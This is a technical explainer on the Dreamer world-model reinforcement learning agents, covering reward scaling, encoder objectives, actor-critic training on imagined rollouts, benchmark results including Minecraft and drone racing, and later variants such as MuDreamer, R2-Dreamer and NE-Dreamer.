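### Rewards of any size

A reward can be 0.01 in one environment and 5,000 in another. With a squared error, the larger reward produces very large gradients and can make training diverge. On Atari, DreamerV2 passed rewards through tanh, which never exceeds 1. This keeps training stable but makes rewards of 5 and 5,000 almost identical.

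DreamerV3 instead uses a function that grows slowly but never flattens out:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|)

A second function turns a compressed value y back into the original:

symexp(y) = sign(y) · (e^{|y|} − 1)

Under symlog, 0.01 stays almost unchanged, 5 becomes 1.79 and 5,000 becomes 8.52. Symlog compresses negative values in the same way, whereas an ordinary logarithm is undefined for them. DreamerV3 applies symlog to observations that are lists of numbers, such as joint speeds, both when they enter the encoder and when the decoder reproduces them.

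Training a network to predict symlog rewards with a squared error can give the wrong average when rewards are random. Suppose an action earns 0 half the time and 1,000 otherwise, so its average reward is 500. The network learns the average of the transformed values, which is 3.45. Symexp converts that back to about 31, so the agent would badly undervalue the action.

The reward head therefore treats prediction as classification. It outputs probabilities for bins spaced from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about plus or minus 485 million, close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. The predicted reward is the average of the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities. The training target is a two-hot vector, which splits a weight of 1 between the two bins nearest the actual reward. If those bins were at 2 and 3, a reward of 2.3 would put 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second.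 For the action that earns 0 or 1,000, the head learns to put half its probability near each value, so it predicts 500. The gradient's size depends only on the probabilities, so large rewards no longer produce large updates.

The critic uses the same scheme, which is also useful outside Dreamer. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) tested another agent on three benchmarks and found that predicting rewards and returns by classification significantly improved its performance.

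At the start of training, a randomly initialised reward head can predict large rewards that don't exist. Hafner and colleagues found that this delayed learning, so they initialised the head's output weights to zero instead. All bins then have equal probability, the positive and negative ones cancel, and the predicted reward is zero.

### What the encoder keeps and what it drops

Because the encoder shares a loss with the predictor, it learns codes that are easier to predict. For example, DreamerV3's predictor draws each categorical variable independently, which is fast. Suppose the encoder used two variables to record whether a cup has tipped, and the cup tips half the time. Independent draws would then contradict each other in half of all imagined steps, with one variable showing the cup tipped and the other showing it upright. The divergence for this code is 1.39 nats. Recording the outcome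 in one variable removes the contradiction and reduces the divergence to 0.69 nats, so the shared loss favours that code. If the encoder were frozen, the predictor would have to use whichever code the encoder had already learned.

Sharing the loss also encourages memory. Hafner and colleagues describe the first Dreamer's objective as an information bottleneck, in which the model should predict images and rewards well while extracting as little information as possible from each new image. The best way to do both is to remember what earlier images showed. If the robot saw somebody fill the cup half a minute ago, keeping that fact in h adds nothing to the divergence, whereas reading it off each new image adds to the divergence every time.

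The drawback is that the encoder can also lower the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. Suppose a greyscale image, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a one-pixel white ball on a black background. If the decoder leaves the ball out, the squared error rises by at most about 0.5. If the ball could be in any of 4,096 pixels, encoding its position adds ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats to the divergence, or 0.83 after the representation loss's weight of 0.1. The loss is therefore lower when the encoder omits the ball. If the memory has already narrowed the ball's position to nine pixels, encoding it adds only 0.22, so including the ball lowers the loss. But the model can learn to predict the ball's position only if the encoder has been recording it.

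Something like this may have happened in Video Pinball, the one Atari game on which DreamerV2 clearly trailed the model-free agents. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss barely penalized the model for leaving out the ball, because the ball covers a single pixel. DreamerV3 later scored about 940,000 on the game, more than the 775,000 scored by MuZero, a strong agent that plans with a learned model. So much changed between DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 that it's hard to say what caused the improvement.

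Apart from its reward and continuation terms, the loss does not distinguish unpredictable details that don't matter, such as flickering light on the table, from those that do, such as the moment the cup's edge catches and it starts to tip. Those two terms help only when a reward arrives or an episode ends. Contact between objects is often small in the image and hard to predict. In the Dreamer 4 paper, Hafner and colleagues wrote that earlier world models could not accurately predict object interactions in complex environments. The shared loss is one possible cause, along with limited model size and data.

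## Dreamer's actor and critic: learning from imagined rollouts

The actor and critic learn mostly from latent states that this world model predicts.

### One training cycle

Suppose DreamerV3 controls the robot with the cup. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The robot acts, and the agent stores each image, push, reward and latent state in a replay buffer with room for five million steps.
2. The agent takes 16 sequences of 64 steps from the buffer, starting with the newest recordings and filling up with random older ones, and updates the world model on them.
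3. The encoder's pass over these sequences yields 1,024 latent states. From each one, the actor and the dynamics model produce an imagined rollout of 15 steps.
4. The reward head, continuation head and critic each make a prediction for every imagined step.
5. The agent combines these predictions into a target for each imagined state. It updates the critic to predict the targets and the actor to favour pushes that led to high ones.
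6. The robot acts again with the updated actor.

Each rollout is brief, but the recorded starting states come from every part of the task, so some rollouts begin with the cup at the edge of the table and others with it almost on the mark. Short rollouts leave less time for errors in the dynamics model to accumulate.

Dreamer generates far more imagined experience than it collects real experience. DreamerV2 repeated each action for four frames, so it received 50 million inputs during 200 million frames of an Atari game. Hafner and colleagues report that its actor trained on 468 billion imagined states over the same period, more than 9,000 for each real input.

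### Scoring a rollout

The simplest way to score a rollout is to add up its 15 predicted rewards. Hafner and colleagues tried this with the first Dreamer by removing the critic. The resulting agent was shortsighted and succeeded only on tasks that reward quick reactions, such as walking. The full agent beat both this version and PlaNet's planner on 16 of 20 control tasks and tied on the other four.

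With a critic, the agent can count the predicted rewards for a few steps and use the critic's estimate for everything after them. The λ-return averages over all the possible places to switch:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [ (1 − λ) v_{t+1} + λ R_{t+1} ]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, c_t is the predicted probability that the episode continues, and v_{t+1} is the critic's estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, R equals the critic's estimate. This is DreamerV2's form of the equation; the DreamerV3 preprint has v_t in place of v_{t+1}, which is probably a misprint or a different way of numbering the steps.

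Raising λ makes the target depend less on the critic's next estimate, which may be wrong, and use more of the predicted rewards, which vary from rollout to rollout. All three Dreamer versions use λ = 0.95.

Suppose an imagined rollout lasts three steps, in which the cup approaches the mark without reaching it. All three predicted rewards are 0, the episode continues, and the critic gives the three predicted states values of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. With γ = 0.997, the agent works backwards from the end:

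R_3 = 0 + 0.997 × 0.65 = 0.648

R_2 = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.648) = 0.644

R_1 = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.644) = 0.637

If the critic's estimate for the starting state was 0.60, the rollout turned out 0.037 better than expected. This difference, R_1 − v_1, is called the advantage. It is slightly positive, so the update makes the first push slightly more likely.

### One false reward

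Suppose the cup is a centimetre short of the mark at the third step, but the reward head predicts a reward of 1, as if the cup had arrived.

| Step | Target with correct rewards | Target with the false reward | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.648 | 1.648 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 1.591 | γλ = 0.947 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 1.534 | (γλ)² = 0.897 |

The advantage of the first push rises about 25-fold, from 0.037 to 0.934, although the push is no better than before. In a full rollout, a false reward at step 15 would still add 0.47 to the target at step 1.

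An error in the continuation head can cause similar damage. If the cup tips at the second step and the head predicts this correctly, c_2 is 0, so later values don't count toward R_1, which is only 0.027. If the head misses the tip and the later predictions stay the same, R_1 is 0.637.

### How errors travel past step 15

The λ-return is also the critic's target, so the critic raises its estimates for the states that led to the false reward. Other rollouts that end in those states then start their backward calculation from an inflated value and pass the error to states up to 15 steps earlier. After many updates, the error can affect decisions much further back than a single rollout reaches. If the actor would reliably reach the false reward, that reward adds 0.74 to the value of a state 100 steps before it.

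Small errors can also accumulate in the critic. If the reward head predicts 0.01 too much at every step, the extra rewards add up to at most 0.15 over 15 steps. But a critic trained only on imagined rollouts would eventually overestimate the return by 0.01/(1 − 0.997) = 3.33, more than three times the reward for delivering the cup. An equal error everywhere wouldn't change which push looks best, but if the error occurred only in one corner of the table, the actor could get more reward in the model by keeping the cup there than by delivering it.

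The critic strongly influences even a full 15-step target. Its 15 estimates have a combined weight of 0.97, including 0.47 for the final one.

In DreamerV3, the extra critic loss on recorded sequences limits this problem, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the loss on imagined rollouts. The rewards in these sequences are real, but Hafner and colleagues still take the value estimates in the targets from imagined rollouts, so the model's errors can still affect the targets. They also pull the critic towards the predictions of a slowly changing average of its own weights, which stabilizes learning but doesn't remove persistent errors.

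### Two ways to compute the actor's gradient

The targets show which rollouts went well. To update the actor, the agent also has to work out how its weights affected them.

The first Dreamer does this by backpropagation through the dynamics model. The actor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each part of the action, and the agent draws random noise ε:

a = tanh( μ(s) + σ(s) ε )

With the noise held fixed, every later state, reward and value is a differentiable function of the action. The chain rule then shows how much the return would change if the robot pushed slightly harder:

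dR/da_1 = dR/ds_2 · ∂s_2/∂a_1

The term dR/ds_2 includes the effects on all later states, so the calculation multiplies together as many as 15 of the model's derivatives.

DreamerV2 on Atari and DreamerV3 use a score-function estimator called Reinforce, which needs no derivatives of the world model:

∇_θ E[R_t] = E[ (R_t − v_t) ∇_θ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that an actor with weights θ chooses action a_t in state s_t. The update makes a sampled push more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Subtracting v_t reduces the noise in the gradient. It doesn't change the average gradient, because v_t doesn't depend on the chosen action.

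| | Backpropagation through the dynamics | Reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Used in | Dreamer (2019), DreamerV2 on continuous control | DreamerV2 on Atari, DreamerV3 |
| Bias from the estimator | None with Gaussian states and actions, some with categorical ones | None |
| Variance | Low if the model is smooth | High, though the critic's baseline reduces it |
| Exposure to model error | Wrong states, rewards and values, and wrong slopes | Wrong states, rewards and values |

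"Bias" here means a systematic difference between the estimated gradient and the actual gradient of the return in the learned model. Neither method corrects errors in the model or the critic, so both can train the actor to pursue rewards that the real environment does not give.

Backpropagation has another weakness, which is that a model can make good predictions and still have bad derivatives. Suppose the predicted return is correct except for a ripple, 0.01 sin(1000a), where a is the force of the push. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 10. The slope errors may cancel out over many random pushes, but backpropagation still loses its main advantage, low variance. With Reinforce, the ripple changes each sampled return by at most 0.01.

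Hafner and colleagues tested backpropagation and Reinforce separately in DreamerV2 against a version that combined both gradients. Backpropagation alone lowered the score on 44 of 55 Atari games and raised it on 5, while Reinforce alone lowered it on 24 and raised it on 18. They suspect that backpropagation did poorly because of the bias of straight-through gradients, which DreamerV2 needs for its categorical states and actions. Backpropagation worked substantially better than Reinforce on continuous control, but DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions.

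A third option is to take the derivatives from known physics. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DiffDreamer*, argue that errors in learned rollouts make gradients less accurate for precise control. In their drone system, the world model predicts moving gates and targets, while a physics simulator predicts the drone's motion and supplies its derivatives. This requires a good simulator of the robot, which Dreamer doesn't need.

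### Return normalisation and the entropy bonus

An actor that always repeats its best-known action won't discover a better one. DreamerV3 therefore adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the actor's choices are. The actor's loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_t { sg[ (R_t − v_t) / max(1, S) ] ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) + η H[π_θ(· | s_t)] }

where H is the entropy and η = 0.0003 sets the size of the bonus. If returns were in the thousands, such a small bonus would have no effect, so DreamerV3 first divides the advantage by S, the range of typical returns. S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, averaged over time. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme returns from shrinking all the others.

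For an Atari game with 18 actions, the highest possible entropy is ln 18 = 2.89, which gives a bonus of about 0.0009. A difference in returns of 1% of the typical range easily outweighs this bonus. When the agent has found no rewards, the bonus keeps its actions varied.

DreamerV3 never divides returns by less than 1 when it normalises them. If the agent hasn't found any reward, its estimated returns might differ by only 0.001 because of noise in the critic. Dividing by that difference would turn the noise into a strong training signal and stop exploration. In DreamerV3's ablation, only KL balancing and free bits mattered more than return normalisation.

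Normalisation offers little protection against false rewards. With real returns between 0 and 1, a false reward of 1 enters the loss at full size. If a much larger false reward appears in only 2% of rollouts, the percentiles hardly change, so the agent doesn't scale it down either.

### Keeping the actor's gradient out of the world model

Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV2's world model is fixed while the agent learns behaviour, so "the actor and value gradients do not affect its representations". Without this separation, the agent could raise the imagined return by giving a tipped cup the same latent state as a delivered one, or by predicting rewards that don't exist. Training on real data at the same time might not prevent this. Suppose the reward head adds b to every otherwise perfect prediction. Its squared error is b², but the imagined return over an unlimited future rises by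 333b. If the shared loss weighted both terms equally, it would be lowest at b ≈ 167, even though no real reward exceeds 1.

Fixing the world model prevents the actor's loss from creating such errors. It doesn't prevent the actor from exploiting errors already there.

### How real data corrects the model

As in Ha and Schmidhuber's iterative procedure, acting in the real environment exposes the model's mistakes. When the robot stops a centimetre short of the mark, it receives no reward. Training the reward head on the new recordings lowers the reward it predicts there, and the critic's estimates fall in later updates. Because each batch starts with the newest sequences, the agent learns from them right away. On Atari, it trains on each recorded step about 32 times on average.

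However, each correction requires a real mistake, which may mean a spill. Errors that make good actions look bad can last longer. If the model wrongly predicts that approaching from the left tips the cup, the actor will rarely try it, so the agent will record little evidence against the prediction. The entropy bonus makes the actor try some unlikely pushes, but rarely a whole sequence of them.

Sometimes an agent can do without the correction. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trained an RSSM on six hours of human-controlled robot play, froze it, and used imagined rollouts to improve a robot arm's existing policy for opening a drawer, moving a slider and turning on a light. Success rates rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points from starting rates of 50 to 55%, without further training on the real robot. The recordings came from the same robot, so the frozen model probably had good data for these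 tasks.

New data can correct only errors that show up in the training environment. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone policy based on DreamerV3 in a conventional simulator. The actor often learned to switch the motors between full power and off, which worked well in the simulator but overheated or burned out the motors on a real drone. More simulated flights would not have revealed the problem, so the researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

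### From Atari to 150 tasks

The first Dreamer's evaluation used 20 control tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of 1,000 steps. After 5 million steps, Dreamer's average score was 823, compared with PlaNet's 332. Both agents learn the same kind of world model, so Dreamer's learned actor and critic made much better use of it than PlaNet's search did. Dreamer was also faster, taking about 3 hours per million steps compared with PlaNet's 11.

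Hafner and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV2 agent for each of 55 Atari games, each on one graphics processor for just under ten days. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 1, DreamerV2's median score across the games was 2.15. Rainbow, the best model-free agent in the comparison, reached 1.47. When scores were measured against human world records and capped at 1 for each game, DreamerV2 averaged only 0.28, still above the best model-free result of 0.21.

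DreamerV3 extended the comparison to eight groups of tasks. Hafner and colleagues usually trained five agents per task, but only one for ProcGen.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Environment steps | DreamerV3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | Better overall than MuZero |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million | Equal to a specialised agent, PPG |
| DMLab | 30 | 100 million | Better than agents trained for a billion steps |
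| Atari100k | 26 | 400,000 | Better than all agents compared except EfficientZero |
| Control from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 | Best in the comparison |
| Control from images | 20 | 1 million | Best in the comparison |
| BSuite, tests of specific abilities | 23 | Varies | Best in the comparison |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million | Only agent in the comparison to find diamonds |

The "single configuration" has a few exceptions. Hafner and colleagues used 200 million parameters by default but 12 million for the control tasks, where they say the smaller model performs equally well. They also varied the amount of training per recorded step between 32 and 1,024 to suit each benchmark's budget. They kept the learning rate, loss weights, discount factor and rollout length the same, which is still unusual across such different tasks.

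Other agents have since improved on some of these results. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* reports state-of-the-art data efficiency among world-model agents that don't plan, in tests including Atari100k and continuous control.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Each Minecraft episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image, its inventory, and readings such as health and hunger. To obtain a diamond, it has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground.

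In each episode, DreamerV3 received 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the route from a log to a diamond, plus small rewards or penalties for changes in health. The intermediate rewards matter because the agent's effective horizon of 333 steps lasts only 17 seconds in Minecraft. With γ = 0.997, a diamond 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing at the start of an episode, while the next tool may be within that horizon.

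Hafner and colleagues also simplified the controls, so that crafting an item took a single action and the agent did not have to hold a key down for long to break a block. The other agents they compared played under the same conditions. After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, a widely used model-free method.

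Hafner and colleagues say on their project page that the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Scientific American (2025) reported around nine days of continuous play, but that figure probably refers to the full training run, which took 8.9 days on one graphics processor with 64 copies of the game running in parallel. Expert human players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond.

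An earlier system, VPT, had also obtained diamonds, but it learned from human play and used 720 GPUs for nine days. DreamerV3 is impressive for needing so little computing and human data, but it was unreliable, with a success rate of 0.4% at the end of training.

### Racing drones

Drones are a harder test of whether behaviour learned in imagination works in the real world. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, trained DreamerV3 to race through gates using only simulated camera images. On three tracks, with five training runs each, it learned to complete the course, while the model-free methods PPO and SAC learned no useful flying in 20 million steps. Training DreamerV3 took up to 240 hours, much longer than training the other methods. The policy then flew a real drone at up to 9 metres per second, but it still received simulated images instead of real camera images.

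The SkyDreamer drone used its own camera and did all its computing on board. A separate network reduced each camera image to a black-and-white mask of the gates. During training, the world model learned to reconstruct the drone's position, speed and physical properties instead of the image. Training took 17 million steps, or about 50 hours. The effective horizon was 3.7 seconds, about the time of one lap on the small tracks, but each imagined rollout lasted 0.18 seconds, so the critic had to estimate the rewards for almost the whole lap.

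On three small tracks, the real drone completed all 75 counted laps, reaching 13 metres per second. Verraest and colleagues excluded one aborted flight, in which the drone's position estimate failed to register that it had passed a gate. They then adjusted the threshold. On a larger track, with a policy trained for 35 million steps, the drone reached 21 metres per second and completed five of six flights. The drone that crashed had its camera mounted at an angle outside the training range.

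DreamerV3 doesn't always beat model-free agents at flying drones. In simulated races through moving gates, Li and colleagues gave the agents measured positions and speeds instead of images. At three gate speeds, DreamerV3 passed an average of 3, 1 and 0 gates, PPO passed 14, 8 and 3, and DiffDreamer passed 16, 12 and 8. Li and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3 struggled to learn the drone's physics while rewards for passing gates were rare. Their comparison doesn't show that gradients through a learned model caused the poor results, because the standard DreamerV3 actor doesn't use them. A compact latent state is also less useful when the agent already receives the relevant positions and speeds.

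## What should shape the latent state: reconstruction, reward or a frozen encoder

Dreamer trains its encoder largely through image reconstruction, but the actor has to choose good actions from the resulting latent state. This is an example of objective mismatch, in which a world model is trained to predict but used for acting, so its predictions can improve without making it more useful to the agent.

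Suppose a game depends on catching a ball that covers 9 of an image's 4,096 pixels, while a video of passing cars fills the rest. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 1, so leaving out the ball adds at most 27 to the total squared error. If the decoder is off by 0.1 in every colour value of the video, that adds about 123. Reducing the 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the total by about 92, more than three times as much as drawing the ball perfectly would. A model with limited capacity will therefore tend to use it on the cars first.

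Burchi and Timofte (2024) ran much the same test in *MuDreamer*, replacing the plain backgrounds of 20 simulated control tasks with videos of driving cars. In Cup Catch, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. DreamerV3 scored 957 with the plain background but only 28 with the videos, slightly below the score for random actions. On three other tasks, the decoded images showed details of the background but not the robot's body.

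### Removing one signal at a time

Hafner and colleagues tested which signals DreamerV3's encoder depends on by comparing two altered versions of the agent on 14 tasks. They used stop-gradients to prevent the decoder's errors from changing the latent state in one version, and to block errors in predicting rewards and values in the other.

DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. One likely reason is that an image supplies 12,288 numbers at every step, while the reward supplies one, which is often zero. This is good evidence that rewards and values alone give the encoder too little to learn from. It doesn't show that reproducing pixels is the best way to provide the missing training signal, because Hafner and colleagues didn't test a replacement for the decoder.

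### Giving the reward more weight

In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept both signals and changed the balance between them. They found that DreamerV2's reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than its image loss, which sums the errors over all the pixels. They then tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, in which the arm had to pull up a lever, pull a handle sideways or hammer in a screw. Changing the weight alone considerably reduced the amount of data the agent needed.

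To see what had gone wrong at the default reward-loss weight of 1, Ma and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recordings of the lever task. At that weight, the world model learned a false connection between the movements of the arm and the lever. It predicted the wrong movements and rewards, and the agent failed to lift the lever. A weight of 100 corrected the predictions in the example they show. The lever's movement changes few pixels but determines the reward, so a stronger reward loss pushes the encoder to record it.

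The best weight differs between tasks, so HarmonyDream learns it. Each of the image, reward and dynamics losses L_i gets its own adjustable scale σ_i, and the world model minimises

L = Σ_i [ L_i / σ_i + ln(1 + σ_i) ]

A larger σ_i reduces the first term and increases the second. If the second term were ln σ_i, the best σ_i would equal the average loss, and every scaled loss would average 1. A reward loss of 0.01 would then get a weight of 100, and an even smaller one could get a weight large enough to make training unstable. Adding 1 inside the logarithm reduces the weight on a loss of 0.01 to about 9.5. An image loss of 1,000 still gets a weight of about 0.001.

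With this change, Dreamer's results on visual robot tasks improved by 10 to 69 percentage points. On Atari100k, the agent's mean score was 136.5% of human performance, a record at the time.

These findings are compatible with the DreamerV3 ablation. When Ma and colleagues removed the image loss from DreamerV2, the agent did worse and its results varied widely. Reconstruction can be the more important training signal and still keep the model from learning enough from the reward. Most of their analysis used DreamerV2, but DreamerV3 has a different reward loss, so the best loss weights may not carry over.

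### Replacing the decoder

An agent without a decoder needs some other protection against collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same output.

MuDreamer keeps most of DreamerV3 but learns its latent states by predicting rewards, episode ends, values and the agent's previous action. Predicting the previous action requires the encoder to record what that action changed. The encoder doesn't need to record passing cars, because they don't help with any of these predictions. Batch normalisation, which rescales the encoder's features using their average and spread across a batch, prevents collapse.

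| Task | DreamerV3, plain | MuDreamer, plain | DreamerV3, video | MuDreamer, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup Catch | 957 | 931 | 28 | 905 |
| Walker Walk | 956 | 950 | 165 | 759 |
| Finger Spin | 819 | 604 | 97 | 644 |
| Reacher Hard | 499 | 733 | 11 | 14 |
| Hopper Stand | 901 | 884 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean of 20 tasks | 740 | 785 | 84 | 517 |

Random actions average 48 on the tasks with videos, so DreamerV3 learned very little there. The DreamerV3 result with videos comes from Burchi and Timofte's own reimplementation, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. MuDreamer also failed on several tasks, including Reacher Hard and Hopper Stand, so removing the decoder doesn't completely solve the distraction problem.

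On plain backgrounds, MuDreamer's mean score fell from 785 to 629 without value prediction, to 648 without action prediction and to 505 without either. With both removed, it learns its latent states only from rewards, episode ends and the dynamics, which again seems to be too little.

Two agents from 2026 replace the decoder with a different kind of loss. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compare the latent state with the output of the image encoder, called an embedding. A linear layer projects the latent state to a vector of the same length as the embedding, and the loss is

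L = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

C_ij is the correlation, across a batch of recorded steps, between entry i of the projected state and entry j of the embedding. The first sum is small when each entry of the projected state rises and falls with the matching entry of the embedding. If the encoder collapsed to a constant output, those correlations would be zero and each entry would add 1 to the loss. The second sum discourages different entries from carrying the same information.

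The loss standardises every entry before comparing them, so an entry that records a small ball counts as much as one that records the background. No entry is guaranteed to record the ball, but the loss no longer depends on how many pixels the ball covers.

R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. Morihira and colleagues then shrank the important objects in five control tasks. In Cup Catch, they reduced the ball to a twelfth of its size. R2-Dreamer did substantially better than DreamerV3 and the other agents on these five tasks. Many earlier agents without decoders train on randomly shifted copies of each image to prevent collapse. Adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer lowered its scores on the tasks with tiny objects, probably because shifting the images disturbs fine details of position.

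R2-Dreamer also trains faster. A million steps on one task took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for DreamerV3 in the same codebase and 6.6 for the official version. Morihira and colleagues suggest that their agent may also cope well with moving backgrounds, but they left testing this to future work.

NE-Dreamer, from *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of loss but compares a prediction with the embedding of the next image. A small transformer, a network that can draw on many earlier steps at once, makes the prediction from past latent states and actions. The latent state therefore has to contain information that will be useful later, for example about an object that has just gone out of view.

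Bredis and colleagues tested this on four DMLab tasks in which the agent explores rooms and has to remember what it found. NE-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer after 50 million steps, with five training runs each. Removing the transformer, or predicting the current embedding instead of the next one, eliminated most of the advantage. On standard control tasks, where memory matters less, NE-Dreamer only matched DreamerV3.

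To inspect the latent states, Bredis and colleagues froze them and trained a separate decoder to turn them back into images. In their examples, important objects appeared and then faded in the images from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, but remained in those from NE-Dreamer. However, all the agents' models had 12 million parameters, while Hafner and colleagues used 200 million for DreamerV3 on DMLab. A larger DreamerV3 might retain more of these objects.

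### Freezing a pretrained encoder

Another option is to use an encoder that was trained separately. Seo, Hafner and colleagues argue in *Masked World Models for Visual Control* that training one model end to end for both images and dynamics makes it hard to model small objects accurately. General-purpose vision networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on more than a hundred million images, so an agent that uses one might need less data of its own and cope better when the scene changes.

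In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested various frozen, pre-trained image encoders in DreamerV3 and in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model. They added a new linear layer on top of each frozen encoder and trained it with the rest of the agent. Across ten tasks, agents whose encoders were trained from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with frozen encoders, and did better on average with unfamiliar colours, sizes and objects.

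Schneider and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images from the tasks themselves and then froze them, much as Ha and Schmidhuber did in World Models. These encoders also did worse than encoders trained from scratch, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain the poor results of frozen encoders.

In one task, swinging up a pendulum, agents with larger errors in predicted rewards tended to score worse overall, with a correlation of −0.66. The correlation for errors in predicted latent states was only −0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the frozen features don't contain enough usable information about rewards. That fits HarmonyDream's results, but the evidence is only correlational, and one frozen encoder performed poorly even though its reward predictions were fairly accurate.

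Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested CLIP and DINOv2 in DreamerV3 with all layers frozen, the last quarter fine-tuned, or all layers fine-tuned. The agent controlled a robot arm picking up objects from a table in one task and drove a car on a simulated highway in the other.

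The two studies differ mainly in how they changed the scene. Schneider and colleagues varied colours and sizes during training and held back 20% of the variations for the test. Jones and colleagues changed things that had stayed the same throughout training. The arm had trained with only one light wooden table, and they tested it with a darker one. The car had trained in bright, mostly sunny weather, and they tested it in fog, rain and at night.

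On the dark table, the agent with an encoder trained from scratch lost 106% of its return. Random behaviour scores zero on this scale, so the agent did worse than random. The arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. The agent with a partly trainable DINOv2 lost 28%. In the driving task, the agent with an encoder trained from scratch lost 79% of its return in the milder conditions and 87% in the harsher ones, while the one with a frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%.

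Jones and colleagues also ran a milder test on the original table, with new objects in slightly different places. The encoder trained from scratch did better there than the pretrained ones, as it had for Schneider and colleagues. The same agents ranked differently in the two tests, so the type of change is the best explanation for the disagreement. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two tasks and three training runs per encoder, but the collapse of the encoder trained from scratch in the harsher test is clear.

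An encoder trained on images of only one table can come to rely on its texture without hurting its predictions during training. That reliance would hurt them if the table varied, so training on a few more textures might give an ordinary encoder some of the same robustness. But designers can't anticipate every change a robot will meet.

Training the whole pretrained network brought back much of the problem. These agents did better than those with frozen encoders on the original table but failed on the dark one and in the harshest driving conditions. Jones and colleagues found that full training had badly damaged the networks' ability to classify ordinary photographs. The networks had lost much of what made them robust. Training only the last quarter of the layers gave the best return under the hardest changes in three of four cases.

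A frozen encoder can also leave out information the task needs. The car drove much worse, even in good weather, when the encoder was a frozen CLIP that supplied a single summary vector for each image. Jones and colleagues attribute this to missing detail about the positions of objects such as other cars.

Neither study found that pretrained encoders reduced the data an agent needed. In Jones and colleagues' driving task, reconstruction and reward losses settled within about 50,000 steps for every encoder, while the dynamics loss took about 150,000. Learning to encode images may therefore not be the slowest part of training.

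### Keeping the task out of the world model

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) went further than DreamerV3's ablation by keeping the task from influencing the world model's losses or its data. They detached the reward head from the latent state with a stop-gradient and turned off the critic's extra loss on recorded sequences.

A separate actor collected the data by pursuing an intrinsic reward, a bonus the agent computes itself, such as one for reaching states its model predicts badly. Keller and colleagues compared 24 such bonuses. They then trained a task actor on imagined rollouts, with rewards from the detached reward head, and tested it before it had collected any data of its own.

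On 25 control tasks that use joint readings instead of images as input, many of these agents matched an agent trained on the task throughout. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, the best reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score after 5 million steps of exploration. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of reward gradients, because the agents also trained on different data. An agent that pursues rewards will record more of the later stages of the game.

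Keller and colleagues next let reward gradients update the world model again and trained the agent for 500,000 steps in Craftax. The best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed 3.1 million to reach 15.8. However, the pretrained agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it used more experience in total, and pretraining saves data only if several tasks can share the model.

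DreamerV3, which uses reconstruction, also generally did better than the other two agents in the comparison, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer, although R2-Dreamer did well in some tests with joint readings. DreamerV3's advantage may arise because the agents without decoders depend more on reward gradients to pick out what matters. Keller and colleagues didn't isolate that effect, and the three agents also differ in their extra networks and loss weights.

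### What joint training gains and loses

The best-supported benefit of training the encoder with the rest of the world model is a closer fit to the task. In familiar conditions, encoders trained from scratch usually matched or beat frozen ones, though not in the driving task, where DINOv2 did better when at least some of its layers could learn. The evidence that joint training improves sample efficiency is weaker, since finding that frozen encoders didn't save data doesn't show that joint training does.

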